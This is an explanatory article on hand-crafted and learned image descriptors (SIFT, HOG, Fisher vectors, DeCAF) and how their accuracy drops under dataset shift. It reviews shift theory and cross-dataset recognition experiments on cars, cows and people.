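# Hand-crafted and learned visual descriptors under domain shift: how image features fail when the data change

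## Visual descriptors and the ways image data can shift

A visual descriptor, or feature, is a vector of numbers that a program computes from an image or image patch and uses in place of the pixels. Raw pixels are poor for comparing images because nearly every pixel value changes when the camera moves slightly or a cloud passes, even though the scene stays the same. A useful descriptor changes little in these cases but a lot when the image shows a different object. Programs use descriptors mainly for classification, such as deciding whether a photograph contains a cow, and for matching, such as finding the same corner of a building in two photographs.

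The older descriptors are called "hand-crafted" because people wrote their formulas. Summaries built from such descriptors were the most common way to represent images for classification and retrieval for more than a decade, according to *From handcrafted to deep local features* (Csurka, Dance and Humenberger, 2018). In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, beat them by a large margin in the yearly contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's descriptors are "learned", meaning that a training procedure fitted the weights that compute them to example images.

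Both hand-crafted and learned descriptors can fail under domain shift, which is a difference between the data used to build a system (the source) and the data it later runs on (the target). How much a descriptor's performance drops depends on what image information it keeps and discards.

### SIFT, step by step

The Scale-Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT) is the best-known hand-crafted descriptor. It is a local descriptor, meaning that each vector describes the patch around one point, whereas a global descriptor covers the whole image. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) gives the full procedure.

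1. The program blurs the image by increasing amounts and subtracts neighbouring blurred copies from each other. It keeps points whose value is higher or lower than that of all 26 neighbours in position and scale, then drops those with low contrast and those that lie along an edge, where the exact location is uncertain. On one picture of 233 by 189 pixels, 832 candidates shrank to 536 keypoints.
2. Around each keypoint it computes gradients. A gradient consists of two differences, right neighbour minus left and the same vertically, which together give a strength and a direction. A histogram with 36 bins collects the directions, and its peak becomes the keypoint's orientation. Everything that follows is relative to this orientation.
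3. It samples gradients on a 16 by 16 grid around the keypoint, at the keypoint's own scale, and gives less weight to those far from the centre.
4. It divides the grid into 4 by 4 cells. In each cell a histogram with 8 directions adds up the strengths of the gradients. A gradient near a border contributes to the bins on both sides, so that a small movement of the patch causes no jump.
5. The 16 histograms of 8 numbers, end to end, make a vector of 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.
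6. It scales the vector to length 1, cuts every entry above 0.2 down to 0.2, and scales to length 1 again.

Steps 1 and 2 deal with zoom and rotation, because two photographs of the same spot at different sizes and angles yield the same patch after alignment. The histograms in step 4 deal with small distortions, because a gradient can move by up to four sample positions and still count in the same cell. Lindeberg (2012), in *Scale Invariant Feature Transform*, distinguishes these two kinds of protection, calling SIFT invariant to translation, rotation and scaling in the image, but only robust to moderate changes of perspective and light. When a flat surface was turned 50 degrees away from the viewer, Lowe still found the correct match for more than half of the keypoints.

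### Which changes of light cancel

A row of three pixels with brightness 10, 20 and 40 has differences of 10 and 20 between neighbours. Dividing the vector (10, 20) by its length, √500 or about 22.4, gives (0.447, 0.894). If every pixel is doubled and then increased by 5, the row becomes 25, 45 and 85. The differences are now 20 and 40, the length is about 44.7, and the result is again (0.447, 0.894). Subtraction removes the 5, and division removes the factor of 2. SIFT takes the difference between the pixels on either side of each pixel, in a blurred copy of the image, but the added constant and the factor cancel in the same way.

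Taking the square root of each pixel, by contrast, changes the normalised vector. The pixels become 3.16, 4.47 and 6.32, the differences become 1.31 and 1.85, and the normalised vector becomes (0.577, 0.816). Cameras and image software routinely apply curves of roughly this shape. Overexposure has a similar effect. If eight times as much light falls on a sensor that cannot record values above 255, the row becomes 80, 160, 255 and the normalised vector becomes (0.644, 0.765).

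The cut at 0.2 in step 6 is Lowe's partial remedy. He reasoned that such non-linear changes alter the strength of gradients more than their direction (in the example, both differences still point towards the brighter pixel), so he limited how much a few strong gradients can count. If all 128 entries were equal, each would be about 0.088, so the cut affects only entries more than twice that size.

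Contrast changes cancel exactly only in the descriptor's 128 numbers. With pixel values between 0 and 1, step 1 discards candidates whose value in the subtracted image is below 0.03. Halving the contrast halves that value, so a keypoint at 0.05 falls to 0.025 and is discarded, even though its descriptor would have stayed the same. A dim photograph can therefore lose matches at the detection step.

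Lowe ran most of his simulations on 32 pictures, including outdoor scenes, faces, aerial photographs and industrial images. He reports that the type of picture had almost no influence on the results, as one would hope for a formula. But he produced the changes himself, by rotating, stretching, brightening and adding noise to the pictures, and he had designed SIFT to withstand these changes. The simulations therefore don't show whether it can also withstand snow, a different camera or twenty years of building work.

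### From patches to whole images

HOG, the descriptor introduced in *Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005), uses similar components to detect people. It lays a regular grid over a detection window, makes a histogram of gradient directions in each cell, and normalises contrast within overlapping blocks of cells. It doesn't use keypoints or align to a dominant direction, so a person lying down gets a very different vector from a person standing up. This is mostly an advantage for detecting pedestrians. HOG separated people from background almost perfectly on the existing MIT pedestrian database, so the paper introduced a harder set with over 1,800 annotated people.

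A classifier needs one vector of fixed length, but the number of keypoints SIFT finds varies between images. An image of 500 by 500 pixels yields about 2,000. In 2004 Csurka, Dance and colleagues solved this problem with a histogram in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*. They applied k-means, an algorithm that groups similar vectors, to SIFT descriptors from their training images and treated the centre of each group as a "visual word". For a new image, the program assigns each local descriptor to the nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. With 1,000 words, an image of any size becomes a vector of 1,000 counts. This method, called the bag of visual words, ignores where in the image a word occurred.

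The bag of visual words also ignores how far each descriptor lies from its word. The Fisher vector, described by Sánchez, Perronnin and colleagues in *Image Classification with the Fisher Vector*, keeps that information. It replaces the cluster centres with a mixture of K Gaussian distributions, each with a weight, a mean and a spread. For each Gaussian, it records whether the image's local descriptors fall there more often than expected, in which direction they deviate from the mean on average, and whether they scatter more or less widely than the fitted spread. If each local descriptor has D numbers, the Fisher vector has (2D + 1) × K numbers per image. Sánchez and colleagues show that the bag of visual words is the special case that records only how often descriptors fall in each Gaussian.

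These vectors get long. In *What is the right way to represent document images?*, Csurka, Larlus and colleagues (2016) shortened SIFT from 128 to 77 numbers, added the position and scale of the patch to make 80, and used 256 Gaussians. Without the "how often" part, each page's vector had 2 × 80 × 256 = 40,960 numbers.

Local descriptors that follow the fitted mixture contribute about zero to the Fisher vector, because their deviations average out. Sánchez and colleagues consider this a strength, since it removes ordinary background and keeps what is special about the image. But what counts as ordinary depends on the images used to fit the mixture. In a collection with a different typical texture, such as scanned paper when the mixture was fitted to holiday photographs, the background no longer averages to zero, and every image carries a similar offset unrelated to its class.

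### Descriptors from networks

Csurka, Larlus and colleagues describe a convolutional network as a chain of functions, one per layer, each with its own weights. The first layer takes the image as input, and every later layer takes the output of the one before it. The early layers slide small filters across the image and record how strongly each filter responds at each place. Between them, simple operations set negative responses to zero and shrink the response maps by keeping the largest value in each neighbourhood. The last layers combine everything into one vector and turn it into a probability for each class. AlexNet has five layers of filters followed by three fully connected layers, the first two with 4,096 outputs each. The outputs of the second fully connected layer, just before the final one, can be used as a descriptor of the image.

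A vision transformer, the other common design, cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector that includes a code for its position. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted mixture of the others, using weights that depend on the content of the patches. The descriptor is either the average of the final patch vectors or an extra vector that the network updates alongside them to summarise the image.

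Frozen features are the outputs of a network whose weights stay fixed after training. Researchers often test them with a linear probe, a classifier that computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and picks the class with the highest sum. Because the probe is so simple, high accuracy indicates that the features already contained the information in an easily usable form. Probes also help to locate a failure. If a probe fitted on source images does badly on target images, researchers can fit a second probe on labelled target images. If the second probe does well, the features still contain what the task needs, and the first probe relied on the wrong part of them.

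Sliding the same filter across the whole image gives a network's descriptor some tolerance to shifts in position, but the architecture guarantees little else. For example, a filter might subtract each pixel from the next, subtract a further 15 and set negative results to zero. On the row 10, 20, 40 it yields 0 and 5. Doubling the pixel values and adding 5 gives the row 25, 45, 85, on which the filter yields 5 and 25. No rescaling turns one pair into the other, so the filter's output still depends on the change of contrast that SIFT cancels. Many networks contain normalisation layers that undo part of this effect, and later layers can learn to undo more.

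Whether learned features ignore changes in lighting depends on the training images. If the training set contains photographs of cows taken from noon to dusk, all labelled "cow", strong sensitivity to brightness causes errors, so training reduces it. If every cow is photographed at noon, nothing in training corrects a sensitivity to dusk. If most cows appear at noon and most horses at dusk, sensitivity to light lowers the training error, so training strengthens it. Engineers widen the range of images by cropping, mirroring and recolouring them, which helps with the variations they anticipated. SIFT's response to a change of contrast, by comparison, can be derived in a short calculation that holds for any image.

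### How much of a hand-crafted pipeline is fitted

The contrast between hand-crafted and learned descriptors is less clear in practice, because hand-crafted descriptors are rarely used alone. Before building a Fisher vector, engineers usually compress the local descriptors with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the vectors vary most. These directions are computed from data, as are several other parts of the pipeline.

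| Stage | What people decide | What comes from a collection of images |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT | Gradients, histograms, normalisation | A few constants found by trial, such as the 4 by 4 grid and the cut at 0.2 |
| PCA | How many directions to keep | The directions |
| Visual words or Gaussian mixture | How words are counted or deviations recorded | The centres, or the weights, means and spreads |
| Classifier | Its form, for example linear | Its weights |
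| Network | The arrangement of layers, the training objective | The weights of all layers, often many millions |

Labels can affect stages of the pipeline before the classifier. For their bag of visual words, Csurka, Dance and colleagues ran k-means several times with different starting points and numbers of words, then kept the vocabulary that gave the fewest classification errors on their data, 1,776 images in seven classes. They state that their goal was accurate categorization rather than a "correct" clustering. So when a SIFT-based classifier loses accuracy on new images, the cause may be the vocabulary or the classifier rather than the SIFT formula. Comparisons between "hand-crafted" and "learned" features are therefore comparisons between pipelines with few fitted layers and pipelines with many.

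### Three ways for data to shift

In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define dataset shift as any difference between training and use in the joint distribution of an image x and its label y. They wrote the paper partly because they were frustrated that the field used the same term with several meanings. They distinguish types of shift by which part of the joint distribution changes.

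The images can change while the rule that connects image to label stays the same, which Moreno-Torres and colleagues call covariate shift. For example, a bird classifier trained on summer photographs might be used on photographs of the same species in snow. A robin should still be labeled a robin, but the training set contained few images like these.

Prior probability shift, or label shift, occurs when the class proportions change but the appearance of each class does not. Suppose a descriptor is twice as likely to come from a cat as from a dog. With equal numbers of cats and dogs, the odds of cat are 2 to 1. In a kennel where 80% of the animals are dogs, those odds become 2 × (0.2 / 0.8) = 0.5, so "dog" is the better answer for the same descriptor. Label shift can also change measured accuracy. A classifier that is right on 95% of cats and 70% of dogs scores 82.5% on an even mix and 75%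 in the kennel.

The meaning of the labels can also change, which is called concept shift. For example, one team of annotators may label pickup trucks "car" while another labels them "truck", so the correct label for the same photograph depends on the collection. No descriptor can fix this, because it gives the photograph the same vector in both collections.

Moreno-Torres and colleagues define covariate shift for problems where the input determines the label, and prior probability shift for problems where the label determines the input. Photographs fit either description. In a photograph of a cow, the cow causes the pixels, but an annotator looks at the pixels to choose the label "cow". Moreno-Torres and colleagues also set aside cases where both factors of the distribution change together, which they considered rarer and, at the time, impossible to solve. The claim of rarity is hard to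 accept for images, because whoever assembles a collection chooses the subjects, framing and labelling rules together.

Without target labels, it may be impossible to know which shift has occurred. Tasche (2023) notes that estimating the class proportions of a target set is in general an ill-posed problem, because different combinations of images and labels can produce the same unlabelled images. Suppose half the source animals are dogs, and 80% of dog pictures and 20% of cat pictures are dark, so that 50% of all pictures are dark. In the target, 65% are dark. Three quarters of the animals may now be dogs (0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 20% = 65%), or half may still be dogs and poorer light may have raised the dark share to 95% of dog pictures and 35% of cat pictures, which also averages 65%. More unlabelled pictures would not show which explanation is right without an assumption about what stayed constant.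 Methods that adapt a classifier to unlabelled target images rely on some such assumption.

### Two measures of loss

The absolute gap is source accuracy minus target accuracy, in percentage points. The relative drop is that gap divided by source accuracy. The two measures can rank descriptors in opposite orders. If descriptor A falls from 90% to 60% and descriptor B falls from 50% to 30%, A is less robust by absolute gap (30 points against 20) but more robust by relative drop (33% against 40%). A is still the better choice for the target data, because its accuracy there is twice B's.

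Both measures also mix the effect of the shift with the difficulty of the target images. If a classifier trained on target images reaches only 65% there, then most of A's 30-point drop comes from hard images and only about 5 points come from the change of collection. A later measure, effective robustness, compares a model's target accuracy with that of other models that have the same source accuracy.

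### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on the source can be expected to work on the target. For problems with two classes they proved that

target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ.

A further term, which shrinks as the number of unlabelled images grows, allows for estimating the divergence from samples.

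The divergence depends on the family of classifiers in use, for example all linear classifiers on a given descriptor. Any two classifiers in the family disagree at some rate on source images and at some rate on target images. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the sum of source error and target error for the best joint classifier, which is the member of the family with the lowest such sum.

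The proof starts from the fact that the trained classifier can be wrong on a target image only if the best joint classifier is also wrong or the two disagree. By the definition of the divergence, their disagreement rate on the target exceeds their rate on the source by at most half the divergence. On a source image, they can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. The target error is therefore at most the sum of the trained classifier's source error, half the divergence, and λ, which is the joint classifier's source error plus its target error. For example, if the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 20%, and λ is 6%, the target error is at most 31%.

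Source error is how often a classifier using the descriptor is wrong on the source images. The divergence reflects how much of the difference between the source and target collections remains in the descriptor. If the target images are only brighter by a constant, SIFT's 128 numbers do not change, so the shift adds nothing to the divergence, while raw pixels retain it in full. Discarding more information does not necessarily help. A descriptor that gave every image the same vector would have zero divergence, but with two equally common classes it would also have a source error of 50% and a λ of 100%. λ becomes large when the descriptor has lost information needed to classify one of the collections, or when the labels mean different things in the two collections.

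Ben-David and colleagues also show how to estimate a simpler version of the divergence without any labels. Their method trains a classifier to tell source images from target images and converts its error rate e into the estimate 2 × (1 − 2e). If the classifier is right 60% of the time, half the divergence is 0.2. At 90% accuracy, that rises to 0.8, and the guarantee is nearly useless. The divergence in the theorem, which involves pairs of classifiers, can be even larger.

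A classifier may still perform well when the guarantee on its error is worthless. For example, a watermark in the corner of every target image would make the two collections perfectly separable but might not harm the classifier at all. In *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation*, Blitzer, Crammer and colleagues tested an earlier version of the theory on product reviews, with clothing as the target. The estimated distances were 0.336 for kitchen appliances, 0.447 for electronics, 0.715 for DVDs and 0.780 for books, and the more distant sources gave higher error. However, they warned against reading their plotted values as estimates of the true error. The order of the distances was informative but their values were not, and the test used only text and a single target.

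λ is the awkward term, since measuring it takes labels from the target. Blitzer and colleagues assumed that it was small and left it out of their calculations. For reviews that is plausible, because praise for a kettle reads much like praise for a coat. For two image collections with different annotators and different ideas of what counts as a car, somebody has to label target images to find out.

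## Recognising cars, cows and people across datasets

Researchers can measure such losses directly in object recognition, because many photograph collections label the same objects. They can train a car classifier on one collection and test it on another. In 2011, Torralba and Efros pointed out in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that hardly any published work did this. Most of the collections were meant to represent the same visual world, so a classifier trained on one should in principle work on the others.

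### Naming the collection

Torralba and Efros first tested whether a classifier could identify which of twelve datasets an image came from. The datasets ranged from COIL-100, which shows household objects on a black background, to large web-gathered sets such as ImageNet. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier that separates classes by the widest possible margin, on 1,000 images from each dataset. They tried four simple descriptors: a 32-by-32-pixel greyscale thumbnail, a colour thumbnail of the same size, gist (a coarse summary of a scene's layout) and a bag of visual words built from HOG.

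The best of these classifiers named the right collection for 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. Its accuracy was still rising when all the available training images had been used. Most members of Torralba's and Efros's laboratories scored above 75% when they had three highly typical images per collection, and Torralba and Efros report that the winner at a 2011 conference got all twelve right.

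Much of this is unsurprising, since some collections consist of street scenes and others of single objects. So Torralba and Efros cut out only the cars from five collections and repeated the test. The classifier still correctly identified the collection for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% expected by chance. Caltech101 mostly shows cars from the side, ImageNet has many racing cars, PASCAL VOC has unusual viewpoints, and in LabelMe small objects often hide part of the car. A dataset signature is a regularity of this kind that shows which collection an image came from.

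A dataset signature makes the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound large, but only a test on the car task itself can show whether that divergence harms a car classifier's performance.

### Training on one collection, testing on another

Torralba and Efros studied cars and people in six datasets. For classification, which meant deciding whether an image contained the object, they trained a non-linear SVM on bag-of-visual-words features, using 500 images with the object and 2,000 without. Each test set had 50 images with the object and 1,000 without.

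They measured average precision (AP). The program sorts the test images by the classifier's score, from highest to lowest. At each car, it computes what share of the images up to that point are cars, and AP is the average of those shares. If the list runs car, dog, car, the shares are 1/1 and 2/3, so AP is 83%. A random ordering of their test set would score about 5%.

| Training collection | Cars: same collection | Cars: mean of the other five | People: same collection | People: mean of the other five |
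|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUN09 | 28.2 | 19.8 | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| LabelMe | 34.0 | 24.5 | 26.6 | 11.5 |
| PASCAL VOC 2007 | 35.2 | 32.6 | 20.7 | 27.1 |
| ImageNet | 57.4 | 34.4 | 20.7 | 33.9 |
| Caltech101 | 96.9 | 26.7 | 99.6 | 25.0 |
| MSRC | 68.4 | 26.8 | 78.4 | 29.8 |
| Average | 53.4 | 27.5 | 43.7 | 23.4 |

Car classification fell from 53.4 to 27.5, a relative drop of 48%. No neural network was involved, so a hand-crafted descriptor clearly doesn't protect a classifier from a change of collection. Torralba and Efros also ran detection, where the program scores individual boxes rather than whole images, with HOG and a linear SVM. Cars fell from 72.4 to 44.8 and people from 71.1 to 45.6. (The paper prints a 48% drop for car detection, but its own averages give 38%.)

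Two of the classifiers for people scored higher on average on other datasets than on the one they were trained on. The ImageNet classifier scored 20.7 on ImageNet and 33.9 elsewhere, and the PASCAL classifier went from 20.7 to 27.1. The PASCAL detector for people shows a smaller increase, from 56.3 to 59.8. The classifiers' higher averages are not evidence that they generalise unusually well, because easy test sets can raise an average. The ImageNet classifier reached 76.7 on Caltech101 and 61.0 on MSRC, which are easy for almost any classifier, but only 8.9 on SUN09, 11.1 on LabelMe and 11.8 on PASCAL. Without the two easy datasets, its average elsewhere is 10.6, about half its score on ImageNet.

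Comparing classifiers on the same test set removes this effect. On ImageNet's people, the classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 and the other five averaged 13.1. For both objects and all six test sets, the classifier trained on the same collection as the test set beat the average of the others. It did not always beat every other classifier, since on PASCAL's cars the ImageNet classifier scored 36.0 and PASCAL's own scored 35.2. The effect does not distort the overall averages in the bottom row, because each collection counts equally often as a test set on both sides of the comparison.

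Torralba and Efros also measured the loss by how many training images from another dataset it takes to match one from the target dataset. For detecting cars in PASCAL, one LabelMe car was as useful for training as 0.26 PASCAL cars. They estimated that improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL cars by about 10 points would take ten times as many PASCAL cars, or 12,500. Using LabelMe instead would take 12,500 / 0.26, or about 48,000 cars.

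The problem has persisted beyond these descriptors. *A Benchmark for Vehicle Attribute Classification in Cross-Domain Surveillance Scenarios* (2026) notes that researchers working on reading number plates and recognising a car's make or colour still consistently find performance drops when training and test images come from different sources.

### Four causes

Torralba and Efros name four likely causes of the drop.

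- Selection bias comes from which images enter a collection. A keyword search on the web and a walk through a city with a camera yield different cars.
- Capture bias comes from how people take photographs. They tend to put the object in the centre, and a web search for "mug" returned almost only mugs with the handle on the right.
- Label bias (or category bias) comes from vague categories. One annotator writes "grass" and another writes "lawn".
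- Negative-set bias comes from the images without the object. These define "not a car" for the classifier, and every collection has a different sample of them.

Label bias can be as crude as two datasets using the same word for different objects. In 2014 Tommasi and Tuytelaars, in *A Testbed for Cross-Dataset Analysis*, merged the categories of twelve collections and found that "bat" usually meant the animal, but in SUN meant the kind used to hit a ball. "Saddle" meant a horse's saddle in Caltech256 and a bicycle's in SUN. They left such categories out, so experiments on their merged data probably understate the harm from inconsistent labels.

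Missing labels are harder to fix. *Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) examined four collections that researchers still use together for this kind of test (Caltech101, LabelMe, SUN09 and PASCAL VOC 2007). The main fault was unlabelled objects, such as a car or a chair in a picture labelled "person". Caltech101 was fairly clean, but LabelMe and SUN09 were much less so.

Differences in labels explain only part of the loss in performance across datasets. *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026) scored detectors only on the categories shared by the training and test collections, and performance still dropped sharply.

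Torralba and Efros thought that negative-set bias got the least attention, and they ran an experiment to isolate it. They trained a car detector on each collection and tested it on cars from that same collection, but drew the negatives from all six collections pooled, keeping their number the same. AP fell from 67.6 to 53.8 for SUN09, from 62.4 to 51.3 for LabelMe and from 56.3 to 47.1 for PASCAL. Since the cars came from the same source as before, the loss must be due to the new negatives, some of which scored higher than real cars.

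AP rose from 60.5 to 65.2 for ImageNet, which Torralba and Efros attribute to the variety of its own negatives. It stayed at 97.7 for Caltech101 and fell from 74.5 to 70.0 for MSRC, and they considered both datasets too easy. An unlabelled car among the pooled negatives would also count as an error, so label bias may explain part of the drop in AP.

A poor negative set can also hide a fault completely. If every boat in a collection is on water and few other pictures show water, a classifier can find the boats by detecting water and still get an excellent score on that collection. Only pictures of empty lakes and rivers would expose the shortcut, however many boats the collection had.

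### The same tests with a learned descriptor

By 2015 many researchers used DeCAF features, the activations of the upper layers of a network with AlexNet's architecture trained on ImageNet. DeCAF6 and DeCAF7 come from its sixth and seventh layers. These features had done so well on so many tasks that Tommasi, Patricia and colleagues (2015) asked in *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* whether they might be "universal features", and compared them with a bag of 1,000 visual words built from SIFT.

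They repeated the naming game on the twelve merged collections, which only partly overlap with the original twelve. DeCAF features separated the collections much better than SIFT did. To rule out differences in subject matter, they repeated it on four collections with the same 40 categories in equal numbers, and DeCAF again did better. SIFT, for example, mistook ImageNet pictures with plain backgrounds for pictures from Caltech256, where white backgrounds and standard poses are typical. DeCAF classified many of these correctly. The learned features kept more information about both where an image came from and what it showed.

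In the next experiment, this extra information can help or be useless, depending on the object. ETH80 contains toys photographed against a blue background from 41 directions, while MSRCORID contains ordinary photographs of real objects. Tommasi and colleagues trained linear SVMs to recognise cars and cows in each dataset. The scores below are AP for the classifiers trained on the toys.

| Trained on ETH80 toys | SIFT words | DeCAF6 |
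|---|---|---|
| Cars, tested on ETH80 | 98.5 | 100.0 |
| Cars, tested on MSRCORID | 25.2 | 93.5 |
| Cows, tested on ETH80 | 29.8 | 91.9 |
| Cows, tested on MSRCORID | 2.0 | 4.1 |

With DeCAF, a classifier trained on toy cars recognised real cars almost perfectly. For cows, DeCAF greatly improved results on the toys in ETH80 but barely improved them on real animals. The test on real animals had 18 cows among 1,018 images, so random ordering would score about 2, and DeCAF's score of 4.1 is barely better. Testing the cow classifier only on ETH80 would not have revealed this failure.

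Tommasi and colleagues suggest that the network's training may be part of the reason, because "car" was among its 1,000 categories and "cow" was not. The network had therefore already learned from many photographs to give different cars similar features. This is plausible, but two objects are too few to establish it. The difference could also arise because cows bend and cars don't, or because a toy car looks more like a real car than a toy cow looks like a real cow.

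A variant with fixed negatives gives a further clue. Tommasi and colleagues tested the cow classifiers on cows from the other collections but took all negatives from the collection used for training. For the DeCAF6 classifier trained on real cows from MSRCORID, the average on the other three collections jumped from 23.3 to 59.8. So unfamiliar negatives had caused much of its loss, and a better descriptor had not cured that. For the classifier trained on toy cows the average only moved from 5.6 to 6.2. Its trouble lay with the cows. (The variant is not perfectly clean, because cows and negatives now come from different collections, and any difference between the collections may help or hinder the ranking.)

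DeCAF did not always beat SIFT, even within a single collection. With training and testing both on PASCAL, SIFT scored 28.6 on cars, DeCAF6 26.2 and DeCAF7 only 14.5. Tommasi and colleagues attribute this to the labels, since a PASCAL image used as an example of "person" may also contain a car. A descriptor that detects such cars more reliably can then score worse, because these detections count as mistakes.

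### A smaller relative drop and a larger gap

The comparison is less clear with 40 categories. Tommasi and colleagues trained classifiers on 15 images per category from Caltech256, ImageNet or SUN, and measured the percentage of test images classified correctly. Random guessing would get 2.5% right.

With SIFT, the classifier trained on Caltech256 correctly labelled 25.15% of Caltech256 images, 15.05% of ImageNet images and 9.35% of SUN images. The last two average 12.20%, so the absolute gap is 12.95 points and the relative drop is 12.95 / 25.15, or 51.5%. With DeCAF7, the three figures were 73.15%, 56.05% and 20.20%. The last two average 38.1%, so the absolute gap is 35.0 points and the relative drop is 47.9%. DeCAF7 is therefore slightly more robust than SIFT when measured by relative drop, but its absolute gap is almost three times as large.

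| Trained on | Descriptor | Same collection (%) | Mean of the other two (%) | Absolute gap (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 | SIFT words | 25.2 | 12.2 | 13.0 | 51.5% |
| Caltech256 | DeCAF7 | 73.2 | 38.1 | 35.0 | 47.9% |
| ImageNet | SIFT words | 17.9 | 11.8 | 6.1 | 34.0% |
| ImageNet | DeCAF7 | 64.9 | 43.4 | 21.5 | 33.2% |
| SUN | SIFT words | 13.6 | 7.9 | 5.7 | 42.1% |
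| SUN | DeCAF7 | 30.1 | 22.3 | 7.8 | 26.0% |

All three training collections show the same pattern. Tommasi and colleagues distrusted the relative drop because it ignores the starting level: losing 75% of a perfect score differs from losing 75% of a poor one. They proposed a cross-dataset measure,

CD = 1 / (1 + exp(−(Self − Mean Others) / 100)),

where Self is the score on the training collection and Mean Others the average on the rest. A value above 0.5 indicates bias. For Caltech256, CD is 0.53 with SIFT and 0.59 with DeCAF7 (the paper prints 0.58), so by this measure the learned descriptor made the bias worse.

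However, CD depends only on the absolute gap. A fall from 100 to 70 and a fall from 40 to 10 both give 1 / (1 + exp(−0.3)) = 0.574, although the relative drops are 30% and 75%. The exponential rescales the gap without changing the order of results, and it makes the numbers harder to read because the largest possible gap, 100 points, gives only 0.73. Tommasi and colleagues describe significant bias as a value close to 1, which the formula cannot produce.

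DeCAF7 was still clearly better than SIFT on the target images. With classifiers trained on Caltech256, it correctly classified more than three times as many ImageNet images as SIFT and about twice as many SUN images. Its accuracy fell from 73.15% on Caltech256 to 20.20% on SUN, but much of that drop comes from SUN's harder images, where objects are often small or half hidden. Even a DeCAF7 classifier trained on SUN reached only 30.05%, so training on Caltech256 instead accounts for only about 10 of the 53 points lost.

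DeCAF's network was trained on ImageNet, which complicates that dataset's place in this comparison. With DeCAF7, the ImageNet row shows the best transfer of all, 64.10% on Caltech256 against 64.90% on ImageNet, and Tommasi and colleagues concede that the network's origin may partly explain this. The SIFT features also depended partly on ImageNet, because Tommasi and Tuytelaars took their 1,000 visual words from a vocabulary built by clustering SIFT vectors from ImageNet pictures. But that clustering didn't use the categories, whereas DeCAF's network was trained to separate them.

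### Modelling the bias

If each collection is a distorted sample of the same world, perhaps a training procedure can estimate the distortion and remove it. In 2012 Khosla, Zhou and colleagues, in *Undoing the Damage of Dataset Bias*, built a linear classifier on this idea, which Tommasi and colleagues call Unbias. It has one vector of weights w for the "visual world" and one bias vector Δᵢ for each training collection i. An image from collection i has to get the right answer twice, once from w alone and once from w + Δᵢ. Training minimises

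½‖w‖² + (μ/2) Σ‖Δᵢ‖² + C₁ × (errors of w) + C₂ × (errors of w + Δᵢ),

where an "error" measures how far an image falls short of the required margin. The number μ sets how much the collections share. If μ is very large, every Δᵢ shrinks to zero and one set of weights has to serve all collections. If μ is zero, nothing holds the collections' own classifiers close to w. On a new collection, the program discards the bias vectors and uses w.

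If cars in SUN09 usually appear on a highway under open sky, an ordinary SVM trained on all the datasets together may put weight on sky. Unbias can put that weight into SUN09's bias vector instead, and Khosla and colleagues found that this vector gave high importance to the sky region.

They tested the method with SIFT visual words on five objects in four collections, holding out one collection at a time. Compared with an SVM trained on the other three collections together, classification on the unseen collection improved by an average of only 2.8%, and detection with HOG by only 0.7%. They also checked whether the bias vectors could be used to identify which collection an image came from, a task the vectors were never trained for. For images of people, Caltech101's vector identified its own collection with an AP of 0.954, but SUN09's vector reached only 0.314, lower than LabelMe's vector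 on the same SUN09 images. This suggests that one fixed vector describes a uniform collection better than a varied one.

Tommasi and colleagues ran the original code on cars, cows, dogs and chairs. Unbias usually beat the plain SVM trained on all the source images when the features were SIFT, but usually lost to it when they were DeCAF7. They attribute this to DeCAF capturing so much detail that the same object looks different in each collection, which leaves less common structure for w to capture. Training on all the images together at least covers more of the ways an object can appear. This explanation fits the naming game, where DeCAF also brought out the differences, but they did not test it directly.

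Pooling solved only part of the problem. For cows with DeCAF7, the better of the two methods reached 86.6 on MSRCORID and 34.3 on PASCAL, while training on the target collection gave 99.0 and 53.7.

Models for other tasks still separate shared weights from weights specific to each dataset. *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) describes a model that predicts where people look in a picture, with a few parameters specific to each training dataset. On a new dataset, SALICON, averaging those parameters gave slightly worse results than assuming that everybody looks near the centre. Refitting only these parameters on SALICON closed 85% of the gap. In that case the shared weights were good, but the new dataset's bias could not be predicted from the training datasets.

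### Fine-tuning and self-labelling

Tommasi and colleagues also tried fine-tuning, which continues training the network itself on a new collection. After fine-tuning on Caltech256, the network correctly classified 86.4% of Caltech256 images and 25.7% of SUN images, compared with 73.15% and 20.20% using frozen features. After fine-tuning on SUN, it correctly classified 41.1% of SUN images and 37.5% of Caltech256 images, compared with 30.05% and 21.35%. Tommasi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on the wrong collection does not remove the bias. Fine-tuning still gave higher accuracy in all four cases, but the comparison is loose because it used thousands of images and the frozen features only 600.

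A much simpler method called self-labelling, which needs target images but no target labels, did help. Tommasi and colleagues used it with Bing as the source and Caltech256 and SUN as the targets. Bing is a collection of unfiltered web search results, and many of its pictures don't show the object. The procedure has four steps.

1. Train one SVM per category on the source images.
2. Apply them to the target images, and give each image the category with the highest score.
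3. Within each category, keep the images with an above-average score and rank them by how far the best category beats the second best. Take the top two.
4. Add these to the training set as if the guessed labels were true, and start again.

After ten rounds, the training set contained up to 20 target images per category. Adding these images improved accuracy on both targets, most when source images were few. Several more elaborate methods that select source images or align them with the target did no better than simply training on all the Bing images, even though Tommasi and colleagues used the target's labels to choose settings for some of them.

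In self-labelling, a wrong guess becomes a training example and can lead to more wrong guesses. DeCAF reduces this risk because its initial guesses are more accurate. With ten Bing images per category, its accuracy on Caltech256 was somewhere between 50% and 70%, compared with 10% to 12% for SIFT. Only the most confident guesses enter the training set, and each correct one gives the classifier an example of the object with the target's backgrounds and framing. Since the features stay frozen throughout, at least part of the original loss of accuracy must have come from the classifier.

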